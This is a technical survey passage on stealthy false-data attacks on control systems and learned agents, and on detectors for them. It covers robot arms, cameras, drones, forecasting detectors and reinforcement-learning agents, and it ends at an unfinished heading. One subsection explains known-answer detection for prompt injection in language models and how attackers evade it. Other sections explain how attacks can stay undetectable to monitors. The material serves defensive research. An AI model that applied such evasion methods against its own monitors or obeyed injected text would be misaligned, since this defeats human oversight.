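A watermark continuously degrades control performance, even when there is no attack. *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2026) proposes a controller that changes its behaviour only as its readings become more suspicious. This defence involves no secret. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the defence completely but can falsify only sensor readings.

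They studied a simulated robot arm with six joints. Its software cancels the arm's complicated mechanics, so each command directly sets a joint's acceleration. This makes the arm easy to control, but in the resulting model a displaced joint doesn't return to its place by itself. Small false readings can therefore add up to a large error without triggering the chi-squared test, as in the original tank.

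The defence adds a second predictor, which starts from the Kalman filter's estimate and then uses only the model and the commands, not the sensor readings. The anomaly score is the squared gap between this prediction and the filter's estimate, scaled by the gap's covariance in normal operation. False readings that shift the filter's estimate a little at each step barely affect any one residual, but they steadily widen this gap.

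The controller multiplies every command by a factor that falls as the score rises. With the published settings, the factor is 0.999 at a score of 51, about 0.8 at 100 and less than 0.01 at 150. The arm therefore responds to commands almost normally when suspicion is mild, but hardly moves when it is strong.

In the simulation, the arm was supposed to hold still while the attacker tried to move its tip about 3.6 m. The attacker kept within the chi-squared detector's limit.

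| Measure | No defence | Chi-squared detector only | Detector and weakened commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the correct position | 3.58 m | 3.68 m | 1.50 m |
| Root-mean-square distance from the correct position | 2.22 m | 2.20 m | 0.82 m |
| Largest distance from the attacker's intended path | 0.05 m | 0.28 m | 2.21 m |
| Average size of the commands | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The chi-squared detector made the attacker slightly less precise but didn't reduce the harm. Weakening the commands cut the largest deviation by more than half, but the tip still moved 1.5 m, half the length of the arm, which could injure someone standing nearby.

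In normal operation, performance should suffer very little. The controller is calculated to reduce a command by more than 0.1% on only one reading in a million, or about once every 50 minutes at one reading every 3 milliseconds. The chi-squared detector has the same nominal false-alarm rate. Gualandi and Papadopoulos equate that rate with one false alarm in 0.95 years, but at this speed it means one every 50 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the model and the noise are exactly right, and the published results table covers only runs under attack.

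Some of the design remains untested. The second predictor drifts, so the controller has to reset it to the filter's estimate from time to time, and a reset during an attack would copy the false estimate into the predictor. Gualandi and Papadopoulos prove that the arm stays stable if the scaling factor is constant, but in use the factor changes continually, and they leave that case to future work. Their attacker also plans only a short way ahead, and one who planned the whole movement around the defence might do more damage.

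### A secret value as a test for prompt injection

Known-answer detection is the published check on AI systems that is closest in form to a watermark. Yupei Liu, Yuqi Jia and colleagues evaluated it in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024). Before an application acts on an untrusted text, it tells a language model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text. If the reply doesn't contain the string, the application treats the text as a prompt injection. Later studies have found that attackers who design their text with this check in mind can often evade it.

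In both methods, the defender inserts something the attacker can't predict and checks whether it comes back. Liu, Jia and colleagues don't draw this comparison. They base their check on the observation that a successful injection makes the model abandon its original instruction.

The proof that dynamic watermarking works depends on an attacker who controls a sensor being unable to separate the watermark from the plant's noise, and so unable to alter one without altering the other. Known-answer detection has no similar link between the secret string and the rest of the text. A model may repeat the string correctly and still follow a planted instruction when it does its real task. Known-answer detection also has no equation for how replies should vary when there is no attack, so its error rates must be measured in experiments on particular models and attacks.

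## Vehicles and plants that rely on learned models

In the water tank, conservation of mass predicts the next level, and the Kalman filter's equations give the exact distribution of the residual. Many newer systems lack either the physical equations or the exact distribution. A self-driving car may get its position in the lane from a neural network that processes camera images, and nobody can derive the distribution of that network's errors. Some operators have no equations for their plant and use a neural network to predict its behavior. In both cases, engineers have to estimate the residual's distribution during normal operation from data, but the thresholds and damage bounds for linear plants depend on knowing that distribution exactly.

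### A camera in place of a sensor

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, study plants of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + Bu(k) + w(k),
y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k),
z(k) = G(x(k)).

The function f describes how the state evolves by itself and need not be linear. The readings y come from ordinary sensors, such as one that measures a car's heading, and w and v are Gaussian noise as before. The new part is the camera image z. G is the process by which the car's position determines what the camera records, and nobody can write it as a formula.

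A neural network p turns each image back into part of the state:

p(z(k)) = Ex(k) + q(x(k)).

The matrix E picks out the part of the state that the image shows, and q is the network's error. Unlike sensor noise, this error depends on the state, so the same position always produces the same error. The error is small where the network had a lot of training data. The paper therefore assumes that q is at most γ for every state within some distance of the operating point, such as the centre of the lane, and assumes nothing about states further away.

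The bound γ replaces the noise covariance R. R determines how often errors of each size occur, but γ only gives an upper limit on their size, so an engineer can't calculate a false-alarm rate from γ.

### Stealth against every detector

Strict stealth means the same here as for linear plants, but ε-stealth is defined differently. An attack is ε-stealthy if, at every moment and for every rule that a detector could apply to the data so far, the probability of an alarm under attack exceeds the false-alarm probability by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, no rule with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the attack more than 15% of the time, however much data it collects.

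This definition is stricter than the one Bai and colleagues used for linear plants. Their ε limits the KL divergence per reading, so the total grows with time and a detector that runs long enough can eventually identify the attack reliably. Khazraei and colleagues limit the total, proving that an attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence over all the data is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.1.

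Not knowing the distribution of the network's errors is a disadvantage only for the defender. If the attacker supplies exactly the images and readings that the system would receive in some other, harmless state, the network makes the errors it would normally make in that state. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, no calculation on the data can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The network's output therefore provides no more evidence of an attack than the sequence of apparent states does, and the attacker's guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the network's errors.

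The argument assumes perfect false images. The theorems prove that suitable images exist but not that anyone can produce them. Real forgeries may contain traces of manipulation that a detector could look for in the image itself.

### When the attack can reach the unsafe region

The attacks in the theorems work as they do on unstable linear plants. The false data contain a deviation that grows as the plant's own instability would make it grow, so the controller keeps the apparent state near the operating point while the real state moves away. For nonlinear plants, the main theorem gives these sufficient conditions:

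- without control, some deviation in the plant grows without limit, even if bounded disturbances act on it;
- with control, the system returns to its operating point quickly, compared with how strongly the plant and the controller depart from linear behaviour; and
- the attacker can estimate the true state accurately enough.

The attacker can then push the state beyond a chosen distance. The probability of success equals the probability that an unattacked system would stay within its usual range for as long as the attack takes. A second theorem drops the requirement for a quick return but guarantees less stealth.

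How unstable the plant is without control determines the damage, because the controller never receives the deviation and so can't correct it. If a deviation of 1 mm grows by 10% per step, it reaches a metre after 73 steps. At 1% per step it takes 695 steps, and if deviations die out by themselves, it never reaches a metre.

A better controller can help the attack stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't know the state exactly gets the deviation slightly wrong at every step, which disturbs the apparent state. The controller corrects these errors as it would any other disturbance, and the faster it does so, the less evidence builds up. An attacker with a perfect estimate of the state makes no such errors, so the only trace is the initial deviation. This can be as small as the attacker likes, although a smaller one takes longer to do harm.

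Neither a sluggish controller nor a less accurate neural network is a defence, however. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable, and a badly controlled car is dangerous even without an attacker. For linear plants, the stealth that the theorem guarantees weakens as γ grows, but normal control also gets worse.

In a nonlinear plant, an attacker who knows only the dynamics, and has no estimate of the plant's state, must meet stricter conditions to stay undetected. These conditions become harder to meet as the intended damage grows, so the attacker has to trade damage against stealth. In a linear plant, lacking a state estimate does not disadvantage the attacker.

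### A pendulum and a car

Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory in two simulations. Their attacker knew the plant's dynamics but did not need to know the noise levels or have access to the neural network. The attacker could replace both the camera images and the other sensor readings before they reached the controller. Replacing the images requires breaking into the camera's software or its connection, not just putting stickers on the road.

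In the first simulation, a controller kept a pendulum upright using camera images and an angular velocity sensor. The attacker drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. The residuals stayed at their normal level both when the attacker's estimate of the state was off by at most 0.05 and when the attacker used no estimate. Less accurate estimates made the attack easier to detect.

In the second case, a car drove at 25 metres per second while a controller kept it in its lane. The deviation began with a heading error of 0.001 radians, a tenth of the heading sensor's normal noise. At that speed, such an error moves the car sideways by 2.5 cm a second, or 75 cm in half a minute, and the attacker could choose the side. Over 1,000 runs, chi-squared and CUSUM detectors set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

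These simulations support the theory less than they seem to. They tested only two kinds of detector, while the definition covers every detector. It is also doubtful that they met the theorem's conditions. For the pendulum, the published constants give at least 0.083 for a quantity that must stay below 0.057, even if the attacker's estimate is perfect. For the car, the paper reports a value of 0.011, which is below the limit of 0.032, but multiplying the paper's constants gives about 0.032. The attacks still worked, which is possible because the conditions aren't necessary for an attack to succeed.

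An attacker with a poor model is easier to detect. Khazraei's (2023) dissertation, *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, without a camera, in which the attacker relied on a linear approximation of the system's motion. When the pole had tipped by 23 degrees, the CUSUM detector's alarm rate was almost ten times its normal 0.2%, but this was a late warning and still meant an alarm on only about one reading in fifty. An attacker with the correct nonlinear model was harder to detect, unless their estimate of the state was poor. In another simulation, a drone was supposed to hover in place, but an attacker moved it 20 metres sideways in 50 seconds.

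### What a stable plant gains

Khazraei also proves that falsified sensor readings can shift the plant's state only by a limited amount if the plant is stable without control, the controller's own calculations are stable, and the controller rejects any reading too far from its expected value.

Rejecting outliers limits the error in each reading, and therefore the error in each command. In a stable plant, errors of limited size can't add up indefinitely, as in the stable version of the tank. The theorem requires no particular noise distribution, so it carries over to learned models better than an exact false-alarm rate does. But the engineer still has to choose a limit that doesn't reject too many genuine readings, and the proof doesn't cover unstable plants.

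### A drone misled about its position

Even when the residual comes from an ordinary filter, a neural network later in the control system can turn small errors into crashes. Panda tested this in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (November 2026), using a simulated drone flying among moving obstacles. A nonlinear version of the Kalman filter combined acceleration measurements with satellite positions. A neural network, trained to navigate from demonstrations and by trial and error, used the resulting estimate to choose the drone's velocity. The attacker could falsify only the satellite positions.

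Panda set the filter's alarm threshold by calculating the largest residual that normal errors in acceleration, satellite position and prediction could produce together, rather than taking it from the chi-squared distribution. This method requires neither Gaussian noise nor a complete model of the drone's flight. But the largest errors seldom occur together, so such a bound tends to be loose, and its false-alarm rate has to be measured.

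Panda searched simulated flights for falsifications that did much harm while rarely exceeding the threshold, then tested other detectors on them. Some of these detectors checked the residuals, and others were neural networks trained on the positions and velocities of normal flights. The table compares the optimised falsifications with two simpler kinds. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked stretch of data a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

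| Falsification | Missions completed | AUROC of residual detectors | Flights flagged by path detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | – |
| Additive | 45% | low | 30–40% |
| Sinusoidal | 59% | close to 1 | nearly 100% |
| Optimised | 28–29% | 0.50–0.56 | 10–15% |

Under the optimised attacks, the drone collided with something in about 70% of flights, compared with 2% normally. Detectors monitoring the path flagged few of these flights, but they received the path that the filter had estimated from falsified positions, not the one the drone flew. An independent measurement of the drone's position might have revealed much more. How many of the flagged flights count as real detections depends on how often the same detectors raise alarms in normal flight.

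Panda also proves that an attacker can cause some harm while staying under the threshold if a small change in the satellite position affects the network's action and that action affects the mission. Nearly any useful navigation system meets these conditions. The proof covers only very small falsifications and doesn't quantify the harm they do, so the evidence for serious harm comes from the simulations.

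During training, the navigation system had also learned to predict its future reward, and the accuracy of these predictions did change under attack. Averaged over a whole flight, they were too optimistic, although at single steps the normal and attacked values largely overlapped. The predictions can't yet be used to detect attacks, because checking them requires the actual reward. That depends on the drone's true distance from obstacles, which may not be available on board.

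### A forecasting model in place of the plant model

The second change is to let a neural network make the prediction. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next value from that sensor's recent values. It needs no training on the plant and receives neither the plant's equations nor the controller's commands.

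The detector first collects enough readings for TimesFM to make useful forecasts. It then estimates the covariance of the forecast errors over a short period that the operator trusts to be free of attacks. From then on, it works like an ordinary chi-squared detector, with forecast errors as residuals and a threshold from the chi-squared formula. When a reading raises an alarm, the detector leaves it out of the history it uses for later forecasts. Anand and colleagues intend this as a second detector alongside one based on a plant model.

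The chi-squared formula assumes that the covariance of the forecast errors is known. A covariance estimated from only a few readings can be too small in some directions, which makes ordinary errors look large. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, standard statistical formulas give the resulting increase in the false-alarm rate.

| Test system | Sensors | Readings used for the covariance | Intended false-alarm rate | Expected false-alarm rate |
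|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 3 | 20 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Power grid with 14 buses | 34 | 200 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold corrects this but lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. For the spring, the threshold would have to rise from 12.8 to about 19, so a residual 22% larger could pass in a single reading. A longer clean period would reduce the increase needed.

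The measured false-alarm rates only partly match the calculation. For the grid, Anand and colleagues report a slightly raised rate, which they attribute to the short clean period. For the spring, they measured the intended 0.5% over 20 trials. The model-based detector had a higher rate on the spring, 2.8%, so a derived threshold can also be wrong in practice.

Anand and colleagues also checked whether the grid's residuals were Gaussian. At the 5% level, 31 of the 34 sensors passed with TimesFM and 32 with the model-based filter. These results support a Gaussian fit for the bulk of the distribution, but a few hundred readings contain little information about errors that occur once in a thousand. The usual calculation of a CUSUM threshold also assumes that successive errors are independent, as a Kalman filter's are when its model is correct, and the check does not establish this.

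### Replayed and stealthy data

In the replay tests, the attacker looped a recording of 21 readings for the spring and 11 for the grid. On the grid, TimesFM raised alarms throughout the attack, while the model-based detector raised them only at the start. On the spring, both detectors first raised alarms 20 steps into the attack, just before the recording started over. The model-based detector stopped raising them after three steps, but TimesFM continued.

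This probably applies more to short loops than to replays in general. A long recording of normal operation contains genuine readings, so once the forecasts rely only on the recording, their errors should be normal too. TimesFM can then detect only the transition between live and recorded data. The sustained alarms may also be partly due to the detector's design. The published version stops updating its history when it raises an alarm, so later forecasts start from old data while the plant's state keeps changing.

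In the stealthy attacks, the attacker knew the plant and the model-based detector but did not know that TimesFM was in use. The model-based detector did no better than chance on the spring and raised no alarms on the grid. TimesFM detected both attacks.

A learned forecaster may not have been necessary for the grid. The attack was designed to evade a test that checks one reading at a time, and it raised the average scaled squared residual from 34 to about 40. Over the 50 steps of the attack, the sum of these residuals would be about five standard deviations above normal, so a model-based test with a long window should have caught it. On the spring, the same sum would have risen by less than one standard deviation, which makes TimesFM's success there more impressive.

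An adaptive attacker who could query the TimesFM detector did much less damage. With a single sensor on the spring, the error in the estimated state fell from 0.637 to 0.007 when the attacker had to evade both detectors. But the test had only ten trials, and the attacker made only 20 rounds of improvements to the attack designed for the model-based detector. A better search might find a more harmful attack. The published bounds on damage don't rule this out, because they require the distribution of normal residuals to be known, and for TimesFM it is only estimated.

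TimesFM's forecasts can also replace sensor readings during an attack. When the spring's only sensor was under attack, the state estimator's error was smaller with the forecasts than with the falsified readings. But the forecasts can't respond to later changes in the plant, so they are at best a temporary substitute.

### Which sources a learned detector leaves exposed

Some detectors learn how several data sources normally vary together, rather than making a forecast. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026) examines which sources an attacker could most easily falsify without triggering an alarm. It measures harm by the effect on a later decision, such as whether a machine's cooler needs repair.

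The main test used 2,205 operating cycles of a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. The detector found combinations of measurements that hardly vary in normal operation and raised an alarm when they changed too much. With eight such combinations, it caught 82.8% of random falsifications of one channel. But in 64.7% of the pairings of a decision with a set of one to four channels, an attacker who falsified those channels could influence the decision without changing the detector's residual, at least when the falsifications were small.

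A power grid's bad-data test has the same weakness, because it misses false readings that satisfy every check. In the rig, an attacker can adjust the scale and offset of each falsified channel, so four channels allow eight adjustments. A detector that checks four or fewer combinations can't constrain all eight, and at least 98.9% of the pairings had a blind spot in that case. When the detector checked all 85 measurements it computes from the channels, no pairing had one.

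A detector with no blind spots can still be unsafe, because it may respond only weakly to harmful changes. Chebolu and colleagues therefore calculate a margin, the smallest change in the residual that must accompany one unit of change in the decision. For one pair of channels, the margin differed by a factor of about 455 depending on which decision the attacker wanted to influence, so no single score describes how exposed a sensor is. Two neural-network detectors had no exact blind spots, but attacks aimed at a decision still revealed at least 24 vulnerable configurations of each in every round of training.

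Analysts are meant to use the margin to decide which sources to check first. Among 680 test cases, 94 allowed an undetected attack that made the machine appear healthier than it was. Checking ten cases in order of the margin typically found four of these, while checking ten in random order found none. But ranking the cases only by how strongly the decision depended on the falsified channels also found four, so information about the detector added little to the choice of what to check. It was more useful for finding where another check would help. In a second data set, used to predict crop yields from five sources, six of the 31 possible sets of sources had harmful blind spots. Independently verifying fertiliser use reduced these to two, and verifying the planted area as well removed them all.

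These detectors have no formula for the distribution of residuals during normal operation, so Chebolu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the cycles in a validation set would exceed it. That set had about 440 cycles, so the threshold depends on the 22 or so most unusual ones. On new data the false-alarm rate was 3.18%, or about 14 cycles, and chance could explain the difference from 5%. But an operator who wanted one false alarm in 1,000 cycles could not set the threshold from 440 cycles without assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

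## Reinforcement-learning agents: the same trade-off for learned policies

In most of the systems described so far, an engineer designed the rule that turns readings into commands. A reinforcement-learning agent learns this rule, called its policy, by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each, and adjusting the policy towards actions that lead to more reward.

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of

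- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward for each step; and
- a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as one now.

The transition probabilities P replace the equation that predicted the tank's next level. In the tank example, P is a bell curve around that prediction. P has no simple formula for a video game, but playing the game produces samples from it.

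### Predicting the next frame

By 2017, researchers had shown that tiny changes to the pixels of a game could make a trained agent choose bad actions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector for such attacks. It uses a neural network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It then runs the policy on both the predicted and observed frames and compares the resulting action probabilities.

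Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 90% and "down" 10% on the predicted frame, but 20% and 80% on the observed frame. The absolute differences add up to 1.4, out of a possible 2. If this sum exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary residual would compare the pixels, where a tiny falsification can be smaller than the predictor's own errors. Comparing action probabilities ignores prediction errors that don't affect the agent's choice.

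Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the frame predictor on a million frames of each game. They then attacked about half of the steps with three standard methods, which changed each pixel by at most 0.3% of its range. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, and by that measure the detector compared favourably with three others that judged each frame by itself. It also kept working when the attack lasted 200 consecutive frames, because changes designed to mislead the policy had little effect on the frame predictor. After an alarm, the agent could act on the predicted frame instead, and it kept much of its score even when a large share of the steps were attacked.

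The detector depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, detection improved as the predictor's error fell, but a street is much harder to predict than a game. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. Lin and colleagues argued that an adaptive attacker would have to start earlier and mislead the predictor as well, but they did not test this and called defence against such attackers an open problem.

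Later detectors use a world model, a network that has learned to predict an agent's future observations and rewards, and compare its predictions directly with measured values. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), the prediction error for a simulated drone stayed below 0.25 in normal flight and rose above 0.5 when an unexpected force hit it. Nudging a real drone with a stick also produced a clear peak in the error. The error in predicted reward was less useful, rising slightly in simulation and falling slightly in the real flight. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) applies a threshold to the same kinds of error to recognise situations that a robot did not meet in training. These tests cover accidents and unfamiliar conditions, so they do not measure how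 well the method works against an attacker.

### A small change can be easy to detect

Many attacks on learning agents limit the size of each change to avoid detection. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that size is a poor measure of stealth because it ignores how the system behaves. They study an attacker who replaces the agent's actions while the agent still observes the true state, the same setup that Bai and colleagues studied for linear plants.

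One of their examples is a shop that can hold 35 items and orders stock every day. Daily demand averages six items and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the shop has 30 items, an order for 5 and an order for 20 both fill it, so an attacker can replace one with the other without changing the resulting stock level.

By contrast, a single extra item can reveal an attack. If the shop has 10 items and orders 5, it can't have more than 15 the next day. If an attacker orders 6 instead and no customer comes, the shop will have 16. That happens on only one day in 400, but a stock of 16 proves that something is wrong. Ordering too few items is safer for the attacker because high demand could also explain the low stock.

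### How long detection takes

Russo and Proutiere treat detection as a problem of quickest change detection. The attack begins at an unknown time, and the agent tries to detect it as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. If T is the average time between false alarms, then for large T the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln(T) / I.

The information rate I is the average KL divergence per step between the distribution of the next state under attack and the distribution that the agent's intended action would have produced.

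If an attacker always orders too few items and the shop rarely runs out, we can calculate I from the Poisson distribution. The formula then gives these approximate delays.

| Items missing from each order | I per day | Delay with a false alarm every 100 days | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 53 days | 80 days |
| 2 | 0.32 | 14 days | 21 days |
| 3 | 0.69 | 7 days | 10 days |

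Tripling the shortage makes detection about eight times faster. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a smaller effect, adding 2.3/I days to the detection time.

CUSUM can reach this bound when false alarms are rare, but only in its original form, which requires the agent to know what the attacker is doing. Russo and Proutiere also tested a detector that estimates the attack from recent data. The agent must know the normal transition probabilities as well, and many learning agents never estimate them.

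### Damage and detectability when the state is honest

In the shop example, Russo and Proutiere compared an attacker who limits the size of each change with one who limits the rate I. They chose settings that reduced the agent's reward by similar amounts, with a maximum change of three items for the first attacker and a maximum I of 0.21 for the second. CUSUM took roughly three times as long to detect the second attacker. The least detectable attacks were random, because a fixed rule produces a more regular pattern.

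The other example is a linear plant with two state variables and Gaussian noise. As the attacker gave more weight to damage, the plant strayed further from its target and the value of I rose. At a critical weight, the attack would have made the controlled plant unstable, and Russo and Proutiere note that such an attack can't be stealthy. Random false commands again gave the attacker a better trade-off than deterministic ones.

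If I is zero, each intended action leads to each next state with the normal probability. States and intended actions then occur as often as usual in the long run, and the long-run reward is also unchanged because Russo and Proutiere calculate it from those frequencies. A perfectly stealthy attack therefore does no lasting damage by this measure, as in the theorem for linear plants whose sensor readings are not manipulated. If the agent also observes rewards produced by the action actually carried out, it has more evidence of an attack, and I is larger.

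Russo and Proutiere suggest that detection may be a better defence than a robust policy. They derive an upper limit on how much reward an attacker can destroy, which depends on how strongly actions affect the next state, not on the agent's policy. This is weak evidence for favouring detection, because some policies may lose much less than the limit.

### False observations in a single step

A perfectly stealthy attack can do great damage when it falsifies what the agent observes. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step task. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3, then chooses one of two actions. Suppose the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing, which reproduces the average returns in the paper.

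Without an attack, the agent always chooses correctly and earns (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1 on average. An unrestricted attacker always shows it the wrong state, which reduces the average to 0. But the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, so it can detect the attack by counting how often it observes A over many episodes.

To stay undetectable, the attacker always shows B when the true state is A, but shows A only half the time when the true state is B. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as in normal operation. It earns a reward only when the true state is B and the attacker leaves the observation unchanged, so its average return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The attack removes five-sixths of the reward, and no test on the observations can detect it, however many episodes the test uses.

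Between these two extremes, the attacker can trade stealth for damage by lying more often in state B.

| Share of B states shown as A | How often the agent observes A | KL divergence per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0 | 0.167 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.0095 | 0.133 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 67% | 0.23 | 0 |

An attacker can do most of the damage without any detectable change. The theorem for linear plants assumes untampered sensors, but here the attacker chooses the observations, which need not have any connection with the true state. Reversing the sign of a single sensor's readings misled the Kalman filter in the same way.

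The result depends on the agent not observing its true reward while it operates. If it did, it would detect the manipulation the first time it observed A, chose the action that should earn 2 and received nothing. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that real agents often can't make this check. An agent may calculate its reward from the same falsified observations, or the true reward may arrive too late.

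### Four simulated tasks and ten people

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested longer tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and making a simulated one-legged or two-legged body run forward (Hopper and HalfCheetah). The agent's detector used a learned model of the task's normal dynamics. A CUSUM test on the detector's scores raised an alarm in about 3% of normal episodes.

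The table compares three attacks on the observations. The older attack limits only the size of each falsification. The constrained attack has the same size limit and also limits how detectable it is. The perfect attack leaves the distribution of the observations unchanged and has no size limit. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm, followed by the agent's average reward.

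| Task | No attack | Older attack | Constrained attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The detector caught nearly every older attack and did no better than chance against the other two. Stealthier attacks usually did less damage, though how much less varied greatly. In CartPole, the constrained attack did almost as much harm as the older one, while in Hopper the perfect attack removed only 29% of the agent's reward.

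In the terms used for chemical reactors, the perfect attack is a hidden attack, and the constrained attack on HalfCheetah is closer to a zero-alarm attack. A lack of false alarms would be hard to notice, because 100 normal episodes in a row would produce none about 4% of the time.

For long episodes, the KL divergence is hard to compute, so the constrained attacks relied on an approximation. The low detection rates therefore apply to one detector and don't prove that the attacks would escape a better one. When Franzmeyer and colleagues compare the attacks' overall success, they count every detected attack as harmless. This assumes the alarm comes early enough for the agent to prevent the harm, which isn't certain when a CUSUM needs time to build up.

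Ten graduate-level students, who were not told about attacks, watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart. They judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video of normal operation. They marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious and 32% of those with constrained attacks, compared with more than 80% for two older kinds of attack. Their false-alarm rate was about ten times the detector's. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to recognise the constrained attacks.

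### What ε means in each paper

All these papers use ε to measure stealth, but the same value can describe very different attacks.

| Paper | What ε limits | Direction of the KL divergence | What ε = 0.1 guarantees the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Divergence per reading, in the long run | Attacked relative to normal | Cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold takes at least 23 more readings |
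| Russo and Proutiere | Divergence per step, in the long run | Attacked relative to normal | Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 23 more steps |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Divergence over a whole episode | Normal relative to attacked | In one episode, the chance of an alarm rises by at most 22 percentage points |
| Khazraei and colleagues | The increase in the chance of an alarm, over all the data | Attacked relative to normal | The chance of an alarm rises by at most 10 percentage points, however long the attack lasts |

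A per-step limit on divergence is much looser than the same limit on a whole episode. HalfCheetah episodes last 300 steps, so a divergence of 0.1 per step adds up to 30, and a detector designed for that specific attack would almost never be wrong. A total of 0.1 over the same episode allows only 0.0003 per step. But Franzmeyer and colleagues apply their limit to each episode separately, so the total could reach 10 over 100 attacked episodes. That is enough for reliable detection if the detector combines evidence from every episode, and only an attack with ε = 0 is safe from such a detector.

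The direction of the divergence determines which rare events count most. Suppose an attacker gives the agent a physically impossible observation in 1% of episodes and changes nothing else. The divergence of attacked data relative to normal data is infinite, because the impossible observation has probability zero in normal operation. In the other direction, the divergence is only about 0.01, because normal data are almost as probable under this attack as without it. Most episodes are unaffected, but detection is certain in those that contain the impossible observation.

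The opposite happens if the attacker suppresses an observation that normally occurs in 1% of episodes. The divergence is about 0.01 for attacked relative to normal and infinite for normal relative to attacked. The agent can never be sure that it is under attack, because the missing observation is rare even without one, but seeing the observation once would rule the attack out. Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, so a small divergence in either direction limits how often a detector can succeed.

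### A detector for agents without a model

Many agents never learn the transition probabilities and instead estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) uses these estimates to detect attacks.

If the estimates are right, Q(s, a) equals the average of the reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. At every step, the detector subtracts the observed value of this sum from Q(s, a). This difference, the temporal-difference error, serves as the residual, and the detector averages it separately for each state-action pair. If the estimates are wrong by at most η, none of these averages can exceed (1 + γ)η in the long run without an attack, so a larger one triggers the alarm.

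The attacker observes the system, learns an approximate model of it, and then feeds the agent states generated by that model, with matching rewards. The model's errors shift the averages. Rani and Franceschetti prove that if the smallest shift across all states and actions exceeds 2(1 + γ)η, the detector will eventually catch the attack and false alarms will become vanishingly rare. They call this condition an information advantage, because the agent's estimates must be more accurate than the attacker's model.

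The proof also covers nonlinear systems and non-Gaussian noise. The noise in the rewards only has to be independent from step to step and average zero, and may include occasional extreme values. But the agent needs an upper limit on its own error η, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much harm the attacker can do before detection. An attacker with a perfect model causes no shift, which agrees with the perfect attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues. An attacker with an imperfect model can also go undetected if the model's errors happen to leave the expected reward unchanged.

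For any detector, the agent's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their method achieves this proportion, with a factor of order (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. In their experiment, an agent moved at random among 11 positions on a line, with γ = 0.4. The boundary between successful and unsuccessful detection was a straight line, as predicted. The expression is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and about 30,000 at γ = 0.95, the value in the shop example, so an agent that plans far ahead may need far more experience than its attacker.

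Intermittent attacks are harder to detect because normal steps dilute the average. If the attacker attacks only a tenth of the time, the average shifts only a tenth as much, so detecting the attack requires the agent's error to be ten times smaller too. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the learning time, so the agent needs about a hundred times as much experience.

### Convincing false images

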